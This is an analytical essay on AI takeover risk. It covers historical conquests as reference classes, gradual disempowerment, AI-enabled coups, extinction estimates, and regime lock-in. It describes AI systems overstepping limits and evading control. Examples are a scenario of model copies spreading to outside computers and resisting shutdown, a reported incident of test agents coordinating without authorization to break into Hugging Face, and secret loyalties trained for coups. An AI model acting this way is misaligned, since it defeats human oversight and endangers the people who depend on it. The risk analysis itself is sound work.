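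Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor and then ruled through puppets. The Spanish defeated the last Inca resistance in 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, usually had about a thousand soldiers. He seized ports that controlled much of the region's trade, although his enemies sometimes had more cannons.

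Better weapons helped all three men, but Kokotajlo doubts that weapons were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans also had more experience of conquest and were better at strategy and diplomacy. They persuaded local groups to do most of the fighting for them. If he is right, an AI system might take control with a modest advantage and human allies, even if it started with few resources.

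Critics could accuse Kokotajlo of picking famous successes and ignoring the failures, but he argues that three such victories by people from the same small region, within a few decades, are unlikely to be a coincidence. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so he didn't have to search through many small ones. He found the third case only after predicting that one would exist.

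He also understates the conquistadors' failures when he says they did not have many. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Afonso failed to take Aden, a port near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513. The Mapuche people of southern Chile stayed largely independent of Spain for more than two centuries.

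These failures matter for estimating how often small forces succeed. But Kokotajlo claims only that they occasionally do, and a few clear successes are enough to show that.

Disease is a more serious problem for Kokotajlo's argument, because smallpox might have defeated the Aztecs and Incas with little help from Spanish strategy. He replies that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

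A small force did not always need an epidemic to gain control of a large population. The British East India Company's takeover of Bengal shows this better than Afonso's victories, because he captured ports rather than whole empires. No epidemic had destroyed Bengal beforehand. In 1757 about 3,000 company soldiers defeated a far larger army at Plassey, after one of the enemy's commanders secretly agreed to change sides. Within a decade the company was collecting taxes from tens of millions of people.

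### Who survived, and who regained independence?

Contact with a more powerful society often led to subjugation, but not always, and not always quickly. Most countries outside Europe were European colonies at some point, but Japan and Thailand were not, and for centuries Europeans held little more than coastal posts in most of Africa. People could sometimes keep their independence by learning from the newcomers or by playing rival powers against each other. Neither Freitas-Groff nor Kokotajlo counts how often contact led to subjugation.

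Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 regional estimates and concluded that about 60 million people lived in the Americas before 1492. The estimate is uncertain, with an interquartile range of 45 to 78 million. Over the next century, the population fell by about 90 percent, to around 6 million.

In a summary published by the American broadcaster PRI (2019), the researchers put the death toll at 56 million, about 10 percent of humanity. They call it the largest loss of life relative to the world's population, though Steinhardt's figure for the Black Death is higher. His list has no event this large after 1500 because he counts deaths within a single decade.

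Researchers disagree about why so many people died. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes the most widely accepted explanation, which is that Indigenous Americans were especially vulnerable to diseases new to them. Other researchers argue that disease was only one of several causes, along with war, killings, falling birth rates and the breakdown of public services.

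Evidence from the Amazon suggests that first contact was especially dangerous. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Epidemics became less frequent and less deadly the longer a society had been in peaceful contact with outsiders.

The relevance of the deaths to AI depends on their cause. If most people died of diseases that Europeans spread by accident, the death toll is weak evidence about how a more capable group treats a weaker one, and an AI system would not carry germs. If forced labor, war and the loss of land killed a large share, the comparison is more worrying. In either case, Europeans took political control from nearly all the survivors.

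Brazil shows that a people can survive without keeping its independence. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) reports that colonization destroyed about 75 percent of the known Indigenous societies there and more than 95 percent of their people. Of the 238 surviving contacted societies it studied, about 85 percent grew after contact, many by 3 to 4 percent a year, which is among the fastest growth ever recorded in a human population.

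Some societies recovered from very small numbers. The median society had 108 people at its smallest, and a few apparently recovered from fewer than ten. In simulations, a society with more than 500 people at contact had almost no chance of dying out within a century. But the growth figures come only from societies that lasted long enough to be counted, so they don't show how likely a society was to survive. Some of the growth also came from migration and groups merging.

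After 500 years, the populations of these societies have begun to recover, but they still live under the Brazilian state and have not begun to regain control of the region. Hamilton and colleagues warn that politics, economics and illegal use of Indigenous land threaten their future.

Elsewhere, most colonized peoples regained their independence, as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* notes in reply to people who expect AI to dominate humans. In 1945, about 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in territories that did not govern themselves. Today, fewer than 2 million live in the territories the United Nations still lists as non-self-governing.

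A country's independence doesn't always restore power to the people who lost it. When Mexico and Peru became independent in the 1820s, about three centuries after the conquest, people of Spanish descent held most of the power. In most of Asia and Africa, the colonized were still a large majority and took over the government when the colonizers left.

| Weaker side | Did newcomers take control? | Did the weaker side survive? | Did it regain control? |
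|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna | Yes | About half of species | No |
| Neanderthals | Yes, though the cause of their extinction is disputed | Only through interbreeding | No |
| Aztecs and Incas | Yes | Yes, after enormous losses | No |
| Indigenous societies of Brazil | Yes | About a quarter of societies | No |
| Most colonies in Asia and Africa | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When one human group subjugated another, the weaker group usually lost control without dying out. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that loss of control is more likely than extinction. Decolonization is good evidence that subjugation need not be permanent, but AI rulers, unlike colonial ones, might not die or depend on human work and obedience.

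### Does the comparison apply to AI?

One species, humans, killed half of all megafauna species, so these extinctions amount to a single case. If humans are unusual, we can infer little from their record about what another capable species would do. Freitas-Groff accepts that humans may be a special case, since no other species seems to have caused many extinctions. He adds that humans are also the most intelligent species, so superhuman AI could be even more dangerous to people than people were to other animals. With only one dominant species to study, we can't tell which interpretation is correct.

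This objection applies less to the conquests, because there were many of them. But they were all between humans, who have similar needs and abilities. The Spaniards wanted living workers and taxpayers, which gave them a reason to keep the conquered alive. An AI system that could do all its own work would not have that reason, so the survival of conquered peoples may make human survival under AI look more likely than it is.

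Another problem is that capturing resources differs from taking control. By Freitas-Groff's figures, government spending makes up about 44 percent of the American economy, but Americans can still vote their government out. Humans and their livestock make up only about 4 percent of animal biomass, yet people could wipe out almost any large animal they chose. He also measures the power of states by the share of people who are citizens of one, 99.9 percent, which has little to do with who controls resources.

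His average is also a share of resources rather than a probability. If AI systems were certain to control 16 percent of the world's resources, people would still control most of them. If AI systems had a 16 percent chance of controlling everything, the risk of permanent disempowerment could be close to 16 percent. Both cases give the same average, so we can't work out the chance of disempowerment from it.

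Freitas-Groff largely agrees. When a reader of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* asked about the loss of autonomy, he replied that AI could be extremely important while people kept their autonomy, as long as they decided what the AI systems did. He roughly guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 percent of the future, a midpoint between his estimates of extinction and AI control. That guess is a personal judgment rather than a base rate. His view that existential risk lies between the two ranges is also a personal judgment, because his data don't establish how much of AI's influence would be harmful or permanent.

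People also design AI systems, which gives them an influence that mammoths never had over humans. They can choose what a system learns, test it and decline to use it. Freitas-Groff grants that this could make his estimates for species too high. He leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because AI could become much more capable than humans ever were and might improve itself.

Cortés's expedition is evidence that choosing an agent doesn't guarantee control over it later, which is a reason not to rely on design alone. The governor of Cuba chose Cortés to lead the expedition and set its mission, then changed his mind and sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés defeated that force and persuaded the survivors to join him. The governor could not take back control once Cortés had his own army. But people have far more influence over an AI system than the governor had over Cortés, so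 the case is weak evidence about how often control would fail.

Finally, people can choose whichever comparison supports their view, such as the mammoths if they fear AI, or asteroids, which have never driven humans extinct, if they don't. Forecasters call this "reference class tennis". Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that people use such comparisons to end a discussion. Freitas-Groff agrees that they should be only a starting point, but replies that some are clearly better than others and that the spread of results still shows which estimates are reasonable. The comparisons also make it easier to see what a forecaster must assume to reach a very high or low estimate.

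His choice of weights affects the result much less than his choice of mean. Giving equal weight to all five classes that measure extinction would lower the arithmetic mean from 3.8 to 2.6 percent and raise the geometric mean from 0.03 to 0.09 percent. With his own weights, the arithmetic mean is more than 100 times the geometric mean. A forecaster could therefore weight the classes fairly and still get almost any answer from a few hundredths of a percent to a few percent.

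The comparisons still offer only weak support for very high or very low estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction. Only the extinction of the megafauna supports an estimate above 50 percent, and a forecaster who relies on it must explain why AI resembles early humans more than it resembles every other capable species or invention. An estimate below 1 in 10,000 has to be based mainly on asteroids and similar dangers, most of which don't pursue goals or respond when people defend themselves.

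## How could AI take control from people or bring down civilization without killing everyone?

AI systems might seize control from people, or people might gradually hand it to them. A few people might use AI to seize power over everyone else. Civilization might also collapse because too many essential services depend on the same AI systems. Humanity's survival record doesn't directly limit how likely any of these outcomes is.

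### An AI takeover that leaves survivors

Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions for AI systems to cause a catastrophe on their own. The systems must be capable enough and free to act without approval. They need access to resources such as money, computers and machinery. They must keep running when people try to stop them, and plan well against opponents. The safeguards around them must be too weak. The list doesn't include hatred of humanity. A system could seek power without it because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to interfere, though it doesn't follow that every capable system would.

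Suppose a company runs most of its business with thousands of copies of one AI system. Training gave the system a slightly different goal from the one its engineers intended, but it behaves well in every test. The copies move some of their work onto computers outside the company, earn money online and pay people to do physical jobs. By the time anyone notices, switching them off would also shut down power plants and factories that millions of people need. If the copies can then defend their position and have some reason to spare people, they take control without killing everyone.

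A takeover could also come long after people seemed to have avoided one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the total chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, according to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. That includes a 15 percent chance that systems built by people take over, and a 7 percent chance that those systems stay under control but build smarter ones that later take over.

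Small losses of control have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages without authorization and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents and moved to contain them.

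By counting incidents like this one, researchers could estimate how often AI agents exceed their limits. But the count would be little help in estimating the chance of a permanent loss of control, because people discovered and contained this incident. Even after twenty contained incidents in a row, the formula for records with zero events would still give an upper bound of 11 percent on the chance of permanently losing control in the next one. The next incident might also involve a more capable system, which would make the earlier ones a poor sample.

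### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. The paper gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's labor, so they can't neglect people too badly. The paper argues that the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without human labor.

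In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending about 70 percent of the economy. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, most of this pay would stop, and people would have less money to influence what companies produce. Companies would also have a reason to let AI systems make decisions, because a firm that waited for human approval would lose business to faster rivals. Students and employers might stop investing in a skill years before machines had mastered it. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise before they collapse, so the early stages could seem beneficial.

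Governments have also relied on citizens for taxes, military service and compliance with the law, which gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights. A state that taxed the profits of AI companies and used machines as police would have less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt. Elections might continue, but the government would lose little by ignoring the results.

Culture is the third part of the argument. An ideology that ruined its followers used to weaken itself, because it needed living people to spread it. If AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, a harmful one could last much longer. The problems would also reinforce each other. Voters might demand laws to protect jobs, for example, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend some of their profits lobbying against those laws and changing public opinion.

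Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose influence. Suppose human incomes grow by 2 percent a year while the whole economy grows by 10 percent, with AI systems controlling the rest. After fifty years, people would be about 2.7 times as rich but would receive only about 2 percent of all income. A historian looking for mass deaths or fallen states would find no sign of this change.

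When disempowerment is absolute, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, because AI companies can pay more for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the remedy would have to be managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and his co-authors think this kind of gradual disempowerment could end in extinction.

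People own the AI companies, so humans will remain in charge if owners can supervise the systems and make them do what they want. A country's shareholders or its government would then gain the power that workers lose, and the danger is that a small group of people will hold most of the power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise, and that some systems might effectively own themselves.

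Critics also question whether the process would continue for long enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People would have strong reasons to interrupt that progress once wages fell, and they would still have votes. Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition to defeat such efforts, since those who resist replacing people would eventually lose out to those who don't. But countries have sometimes kept profitable technologies under tight control, as with human gene editing.

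Norway is a partial test of the claim about governments. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and has since drawn much of its public revenue from them, but it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. A government can apparently keep representing its citizens after gaining a large income that doesn't depend on most of their work. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs teachers, soldiers and nurses. Many oil states that were not already democratic have remained autocracies. Kulveit and his co-authors have identified a real source of human influence that AI could remove, but have not shown that elections, laws and habits would fail to replace it.

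### Seizure of power by a few people

Every ruler so far has needed other people's help. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament, but members of elite units refused to attack, and the coup failed within three days. If AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, plotters would have to persuade fewer people.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's 2025 report, *AI-enabled coups*, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson describes three ways this could happen. Plotters could take over a country's existing armed forces once AI systems run enough of them. A private group could build its own AI-controlled army. Or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power, for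 instance by replacing civil servants who refuse unlawful orders.

In each case, the AI systems would have to obey the plotters and do the work of people who might otherwise refuse. Davidson warns that a developer could train a system to have a secret loyalty. An army might then buy and test the system without discovering that it would obey someone else during a coup. The plotters would also need much better AI than their rivals. If several companies and countries had systems of similar strength, a group that captured one government would still face opponents able to resist it. A coup in one country becomes a worldwide loss of control only if that country can dominate the others.

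Such a coup could deprive humanity of most of its potential if a few people ruled permanently, though it would be neither extinction nor permanent disempowerment of humanity as a whole as long as the plotters stayed in charge.

People who use AI to stage a coup might lose power to the AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the systems with weapons and government, and could not easily use other people to check them. Plotters who understand this risk have a reason to hesitate.

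### Collapse of shared systems

AI could also contribute to a collapse that leaves nobody in control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, they can fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations because they all relied on the same software.

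The CrowdStrike failure fell far short of what a permanent collapse would take. Technicians restored nearly all the affected computers within about ten days, and most of the world's computers never crashed. To bring down civilization, a failure would have to reach power, water, food and communications in most countries, and last longer than people's supplies. Operators would have to be unable to run the equipment by hand. Survivors would then have to fail to rebuild, which most researchers who have studied recovery consider unlikely.

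A deliberate attack could be worse than an accident because an attacker could choose targets that are hard to replace and strike again during repairs. The attacker might be an AI system or a government using one. Christiano gave a 9 percent chance that, as a result of powerful AI or soon after its arrival, most people would die for reasons other than an AI takeover, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He gave an 11 percent chance that most people would die from a takeover.

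The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slower version, her "accumulative" hypothesis, in which small AI-related harms weaken society's resilience until a critical event causes an irreversible collapse. Hospitals might give up paper records, and engineers might forget how to run a power grid without AI. Neither change would be a disaster in itself, but a solar storm that an earlier society could have handled might then become one. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think this less likely than a sudden takeover, but she accepts that her hypothesis needs more support, and without it we can't tell whether either is likely.

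### If AI took over, would people survive?

A human dictator has obvious reasons to keep some people alive. Researchers disagree much more about whether people would survive an AI takeover. The more likely they are to survive, the more a forecast of extinction understates the full risk.

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10 percent, whether or not anyone survives. If 90 percent of takeovers would kill everyone, the chance of extinction is 9 percent and the chance of a takeover with survivors is 1 percent. If 30 percent would, those chances are 3 percent and 7 percent.

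As with collapse, a limit on extinction is a strict limit on takeovers only if nearly all of them would kill everyone. The last column shows the highest possible chance of a takeover if the chance of extinction through one were at most 1 percent:

| Share of takeovers that kill everyone | Extinction, if the chance of takeover is 10% | Takeover with survivors, if the chance of takeover is 10% | Highest chance of takeover, if the chance of extinction is at most 1% |
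|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.01% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 3% | 7% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 10% |

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a position close to the top row in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes the book's central claim, which covers any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques." They write in the book's online supplement, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, that on the current path this technology will, with high probability, kill everyone.

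*But why would the AI kill us?* by Soares argues that an AI system completely indifferent to people would still have uses for the energy in living things and in the sun. If it enclosed the sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to stop people from building another superintelligence that could compete with it. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are alive because some people like them, and he doesn't think developers know how to make an AI system care about people in that way.

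Christiano replied in a comment that a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of involving billions of deaths. His main argument is that an AI system would give up almost nothing by sparing people. He guesses that killing everyone would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's yearly resources today is about $100, and people willingly spend far more than that on wildlife and on respecting gods they don't believe in. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for an AI system to spare them.

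He still expects many takeovers to be deadly, most likely because of war between AI systems. A delay of a few days could lose a war for a system with rivals, though it would hardly matter to a system without them. Weaker AI systems might also kill people because they had no safer way to stay in power. Soares expects less fighting because he thinks a single system could quickly gain a decisive advantage, but he still thinks the winner would probably kill everyone.

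Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He puts the chance of extinction after a misaligned AI takeover at about 25 percent, and expects about half of all people to die on average. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His figures come from three possible causes of death:

| Cause | Effect on the population | Chance of extinction |
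|---|---|---|
| AI systems expand industry and make the Earth uninhabitable | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AI systems want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| AI systems kill people to win or keep power | About 25% of people die on average, if industry hasn't already killed everyone | 5% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points to the average.

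The estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on whether AI systems would care about people even slightly. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and cost less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. He gives an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a small motive to accept this cost. He then gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the systems were impatient or competing with one another. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough to save people is

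0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern, which nobody has a way to measure, at no more than 10 to 15 percent. At 12 percent, the result falls from 68 percent to about 10 percent, so most people would probably die.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that slight concern would not help, because an AI system would have to care about people in exactly the right way. Its other preferences could distort its concern for humanity, just as people who love nature might still want to remove the parasites from it. It might keep an edited version of humanity that it found more agreeable, or enforce the values of the 2020s forever. They present these as examples rather than predictions, and their best guess is that AI systems would not keep people at all.

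But in many of those examples people are still alive and have permanently lost control of their future, which is disempowerment rather than extinction. Part of the dispute is about what counts as survival. Soares replied to Christiano that he would consider people to have died if only an "optimized" copy of humanity remained. Greenblatt also counts drastic changes to a person's mind as death if the person never agreed to them. But he counts a person as a survivor if AI systems scan their brain and run it on a computer with their consent, and many people would disagree.

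Near-certain extinction is the harder position to defend because it requires confidence that no powerful AI system would have even a faint preference for keeping people alive. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict what preferences training will produce. That argument doesn't establish Greenblatt's 25 percent either, and a reader could reasonably choose a figure well above or below it. Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing when they argue that the survivors' lives might be bad. Greenblatt and Christiano also regard losing control of the future as a catastrophe even if people survive, and neither thinks his estimate of the deaths should much change how seriously people take the risk.

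### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, studied whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), the lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, explains that his team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

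They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and widely scattered, and the bombs could not contaminate all usable farmland. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move toward the poles. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible route, though an AI system would still need to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Very powerful greenhouse gases could also make the whole planet uninhabitable, in quantities smaller than the mass of plastic produced each year.

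To cause extinction in any of these ways, an AI system would need to have extinction as its objective, control the necessary physical systems, and get people's help while hiding its actions from them. It would also need to keep operating after society collapsed, because killing the last survivors would take further work. According to the RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable, extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome." An AI system with control as its only goal could skip the hardest part, which is finding and killing the people who posed no threat to it.

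RAND's finding seems to conflict with Greenblatt's view that extinction would most likely be a side effect of industry, but the two studies consider different situations. RAND examined attacks on a world that people still run, where an AI system must hide from monitors and depend on human infrastructure. Greenblatt assumes that AI systems have already taken over and can build as much as they like. With nobody able to stop their factories, they might ruin the climate without intending to cause extinction. RAND's finding is a good reason to doubt that a failed or limited attack would kill everyone, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen after a complete takeover.

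### The case that people will keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a takeover is likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that companies adopt AI systems slowly even when the systems improve quickly, because companies must reorganize their work and learn where the systems fail. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, since their owners had to redesign the buildings around them.

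Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. An AI system can be very good at planning and still have no authority to spend money or run a machine. People can limit its access, monitor it, require approval for important actions and install ways to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. On this view, people can refuse to provide most of Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions for a takeover.

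The Hugging Face incident is evidence for both sides. Isolation, one of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, failed to contain the agents. But the companies discovered the attack and responded, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to handle failures. Slow adoption would also give people more time to correct mistakes, though it wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, which needs no sudden jump in capability.

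Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, the gradual dangers of job losses, concentrated power and democratic decline matter more than a rogue superintelligence. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose to firms without it, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to be bad for business.

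The history of self-driving cars supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis after a serious accident. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding. But everyone can see a car crash, and regulators can suspend a company's permit the next day. When a bank lets an AI system decide who gets a loan, or a ministry lets one draft its laws, people can lose influence without any accident to alert them. Markets and regulators are therefore more likely to prevent a reckless deployment than a gradual loss of control that customers and voters find convenient.

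## What could make a loss of control or a collapse permanent?

As far as anyone knows, no collapse or conquest has permanently ruined humanity's future. Greeks learned to write again after the Mycenaean palaces burned, and most colonized peoples regained their independence. This is the best reply to arguments that use fallen states and conquests as evidence that AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, but the one-in-three chance that a state would end within a century is a base rate for losses that were temporary or hit only part of humanity.

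To forecast the risk of a permanent loss of control, we need to know both the chance of a worldwide loss of control and the share of such losses that would never end. Suppose the chance is 10 percent this century. The risk of a permanent loss would then be 5 percent if half of such losses never ended, but only 0.1 percent if one in a hundred never ended. We can't estimate that share from history, because there has never been a worldwide loss of control.

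Some losses have been permanent for the people who suffered them. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Crusaders had killed about 200,000 of them by 1229, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. William MacAskill gives this example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the very distant future. Other people later won the freedom to practice religions that a pope would have called heresy. But a worldwide loss of control would leave nobody outside it who could later win back the freedoms that were lost.

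### How small the chance of recovery must be

Suppose that an AI system or a small group of people dominates humanity, and that people have a chance r of regaining control in each century. The probability that they are still dominated after n centuries is

(1 − r)^n

If r is 10 percent, the probability is 35 percent after 1,000 years and about 3 in 100,000 after 10,000 years. This would be a terrible period of history, but almost certainly a temporary one. For domination to last, the chance of recovery must be far smaller:

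| Chance of recovery per century | Still dominated after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

A loss of control is permanent if it lasts until humanity dies out. A recovery rate of 0.1 percent per century is about 1 in 100,000 per year, slightly below 1 in 87,000, the stricter upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction. If the actual risk were at that limit, dominated people would be slightly more likely to die out first than to free themselves.

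The same formula applies to collapse if r is the chance that survivors rebuild, but a low r has different causes in the two cases. Survivors of a collapse fail to rebuild if some obstacle remains, such as extreme warming or a lack of fuel. After a loss of control, someone or something must continue for thousands of years to stop dominated people from regaining it.

Nobody living under such a regime could confirm that it was permanent. A permanent regime would be certain to last 1,000 years, but one with a 10 percent chance of recovery per century would still have a 35 percent chance of lasting that long. Observing 1,000 years of domination would therefore favor permanence over that alternative by less than 3 to 1, and observing a single century would favor it by only 10 to 9.

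People who fear a permanent loss therefore cannot point to a proven case, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against them, because a permanent loss that began recently would look just like a temporary one. For example, people lived without states for most of history. Today states govern almost everyone, and we don't know whether people could ever live without them again.

### What has ended oppressive regimes

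We can still ask why past domination ended and whether the same causes would operate in a world with advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* names three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes, which demand complete obedience from everyone they rule. The first is foreign enemies, who destroyed Nazi Germany and drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia. The second is internal resistance, which includes revolts by ordinary people and defections by soldiers and officials. The third is succession, because a regime often softens or falls apart after its leader dies or steps down.

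Regimes also weaken when they lose information. Officials hide bad news from a ruler they fear, as they did during China's Great Leap Forward, when false reports of huge harvests made a famine worse. Later generations forget or reinterpret what the founders wanted.

The main totalitarian regimes have been short-lived. The Khmer Rouge ruled for four years, the Nazis for 12 and the Soviet Communists for 74, but the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a book chapter he previewed on Econlib (2005), that totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk if such regimes are short-lived by nature. He considers it one of the most important such risks if they fell through bad luck and future dictators can learn from their mistakes.

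A regime that escapes one danger still faces the others. Suppose that each of five causes (succession, revolt, defection, foreign rivals and loss of information) has a 0.5 percent chance per year of ending a regime. Together they make a hazard rate of 2.5 percent, so the regime lasts 40 years on average. If AI removed four causes completely, the average would rise to only 200 years. To have even odds of lasting 10,000 years, the regime would need to reduce the total hazard to

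ln(2)/10,000 ≈ 0.007% a year

AI would therefore have to remove all five causes almost completely.

### How AI might keep a regime in power

Researchers use "lock-in" to mean an arrangement of power or values that becomes able to resist all later change. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could produce it. The report uses a looser definition, in which a feature of the world is locked in once people can rule out most of the ways it might have turned out in the long run. *What is lock-in?* collects several other definitions, including one that requires only that something will very probably stay true for a very long time.

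The probability of lock-in depends on how it is defined. If the United States rather than China gained lasting dominance over the world, American laws might keep changing for centuries, but many possible futures would have become unlikely. This could count as lock-in under the looser definition, even though people might still have plenty of influence over their future. A high estimate for lock-in therefore doesn't necessarily imply a high estimate for permanent disempowerment.

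MacAskill's Forethought essay summarizes how Finnveden and his co-authors think lock-in could work. In their scenario, one government dominates the world after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wants its constitution to last forever. The government trains an AGI system to understand and enforce the constitution. It puts the system in charge of robot soldiers and police, which refuse illegal orders and stop anyone from building disloyal robots. It keeps copies of the system in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all. As the working copies learn and change, the government regularly restarts the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

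Succession is the problem such a system could most plausibly solve, because software doesn't age. Caplan considers succession the key to a regime's survival. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping began moving China toward a market economy after Mao's death. In a later Econlib post (2010), Caplan blamed the fall of the Soviet Union on a generation of half-hearted Communists such as Gorbachev, who were not ruthless enough to keep power. An AI system could continue a dictator's policies after his death. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely, then giving copies of it every post in the government, police and army.

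Caplan's explanation rests on a handful of cases, and some don't fit it well. The Soviet Communists stayed in power for 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Kims have twice passed power from father to son without losing control. If succession is less dangerous to dictatorships than Caplan thinks, solving it would prolong them by less.

A government could use AI to prevent revolt by watching everyone and detecting lies. Caplan also suggested, in an extract on Econlib, that a totalitarian regime might use genetic testing to defend itself, since political views are partly heritable. MacAskill thinks rulers might eventually design people and AI systems to support the regime, and would then not need to watch them. Designing loyal people is far beyond what scientists can do today. New technology could also help people share information and organize resistance, as 80,000 Hours points out, and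 it is hard to predict which side would benefit more.

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems would make a coup easier and protect the new rulers from defection afterwards. But the AI systems would have to be completely loyal, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show that developers can't yet count on their systems to stay within limits. An AI system that took power for itself would not need people's loyalty, but it would still have to make sure that its copies and successors shared its goals.

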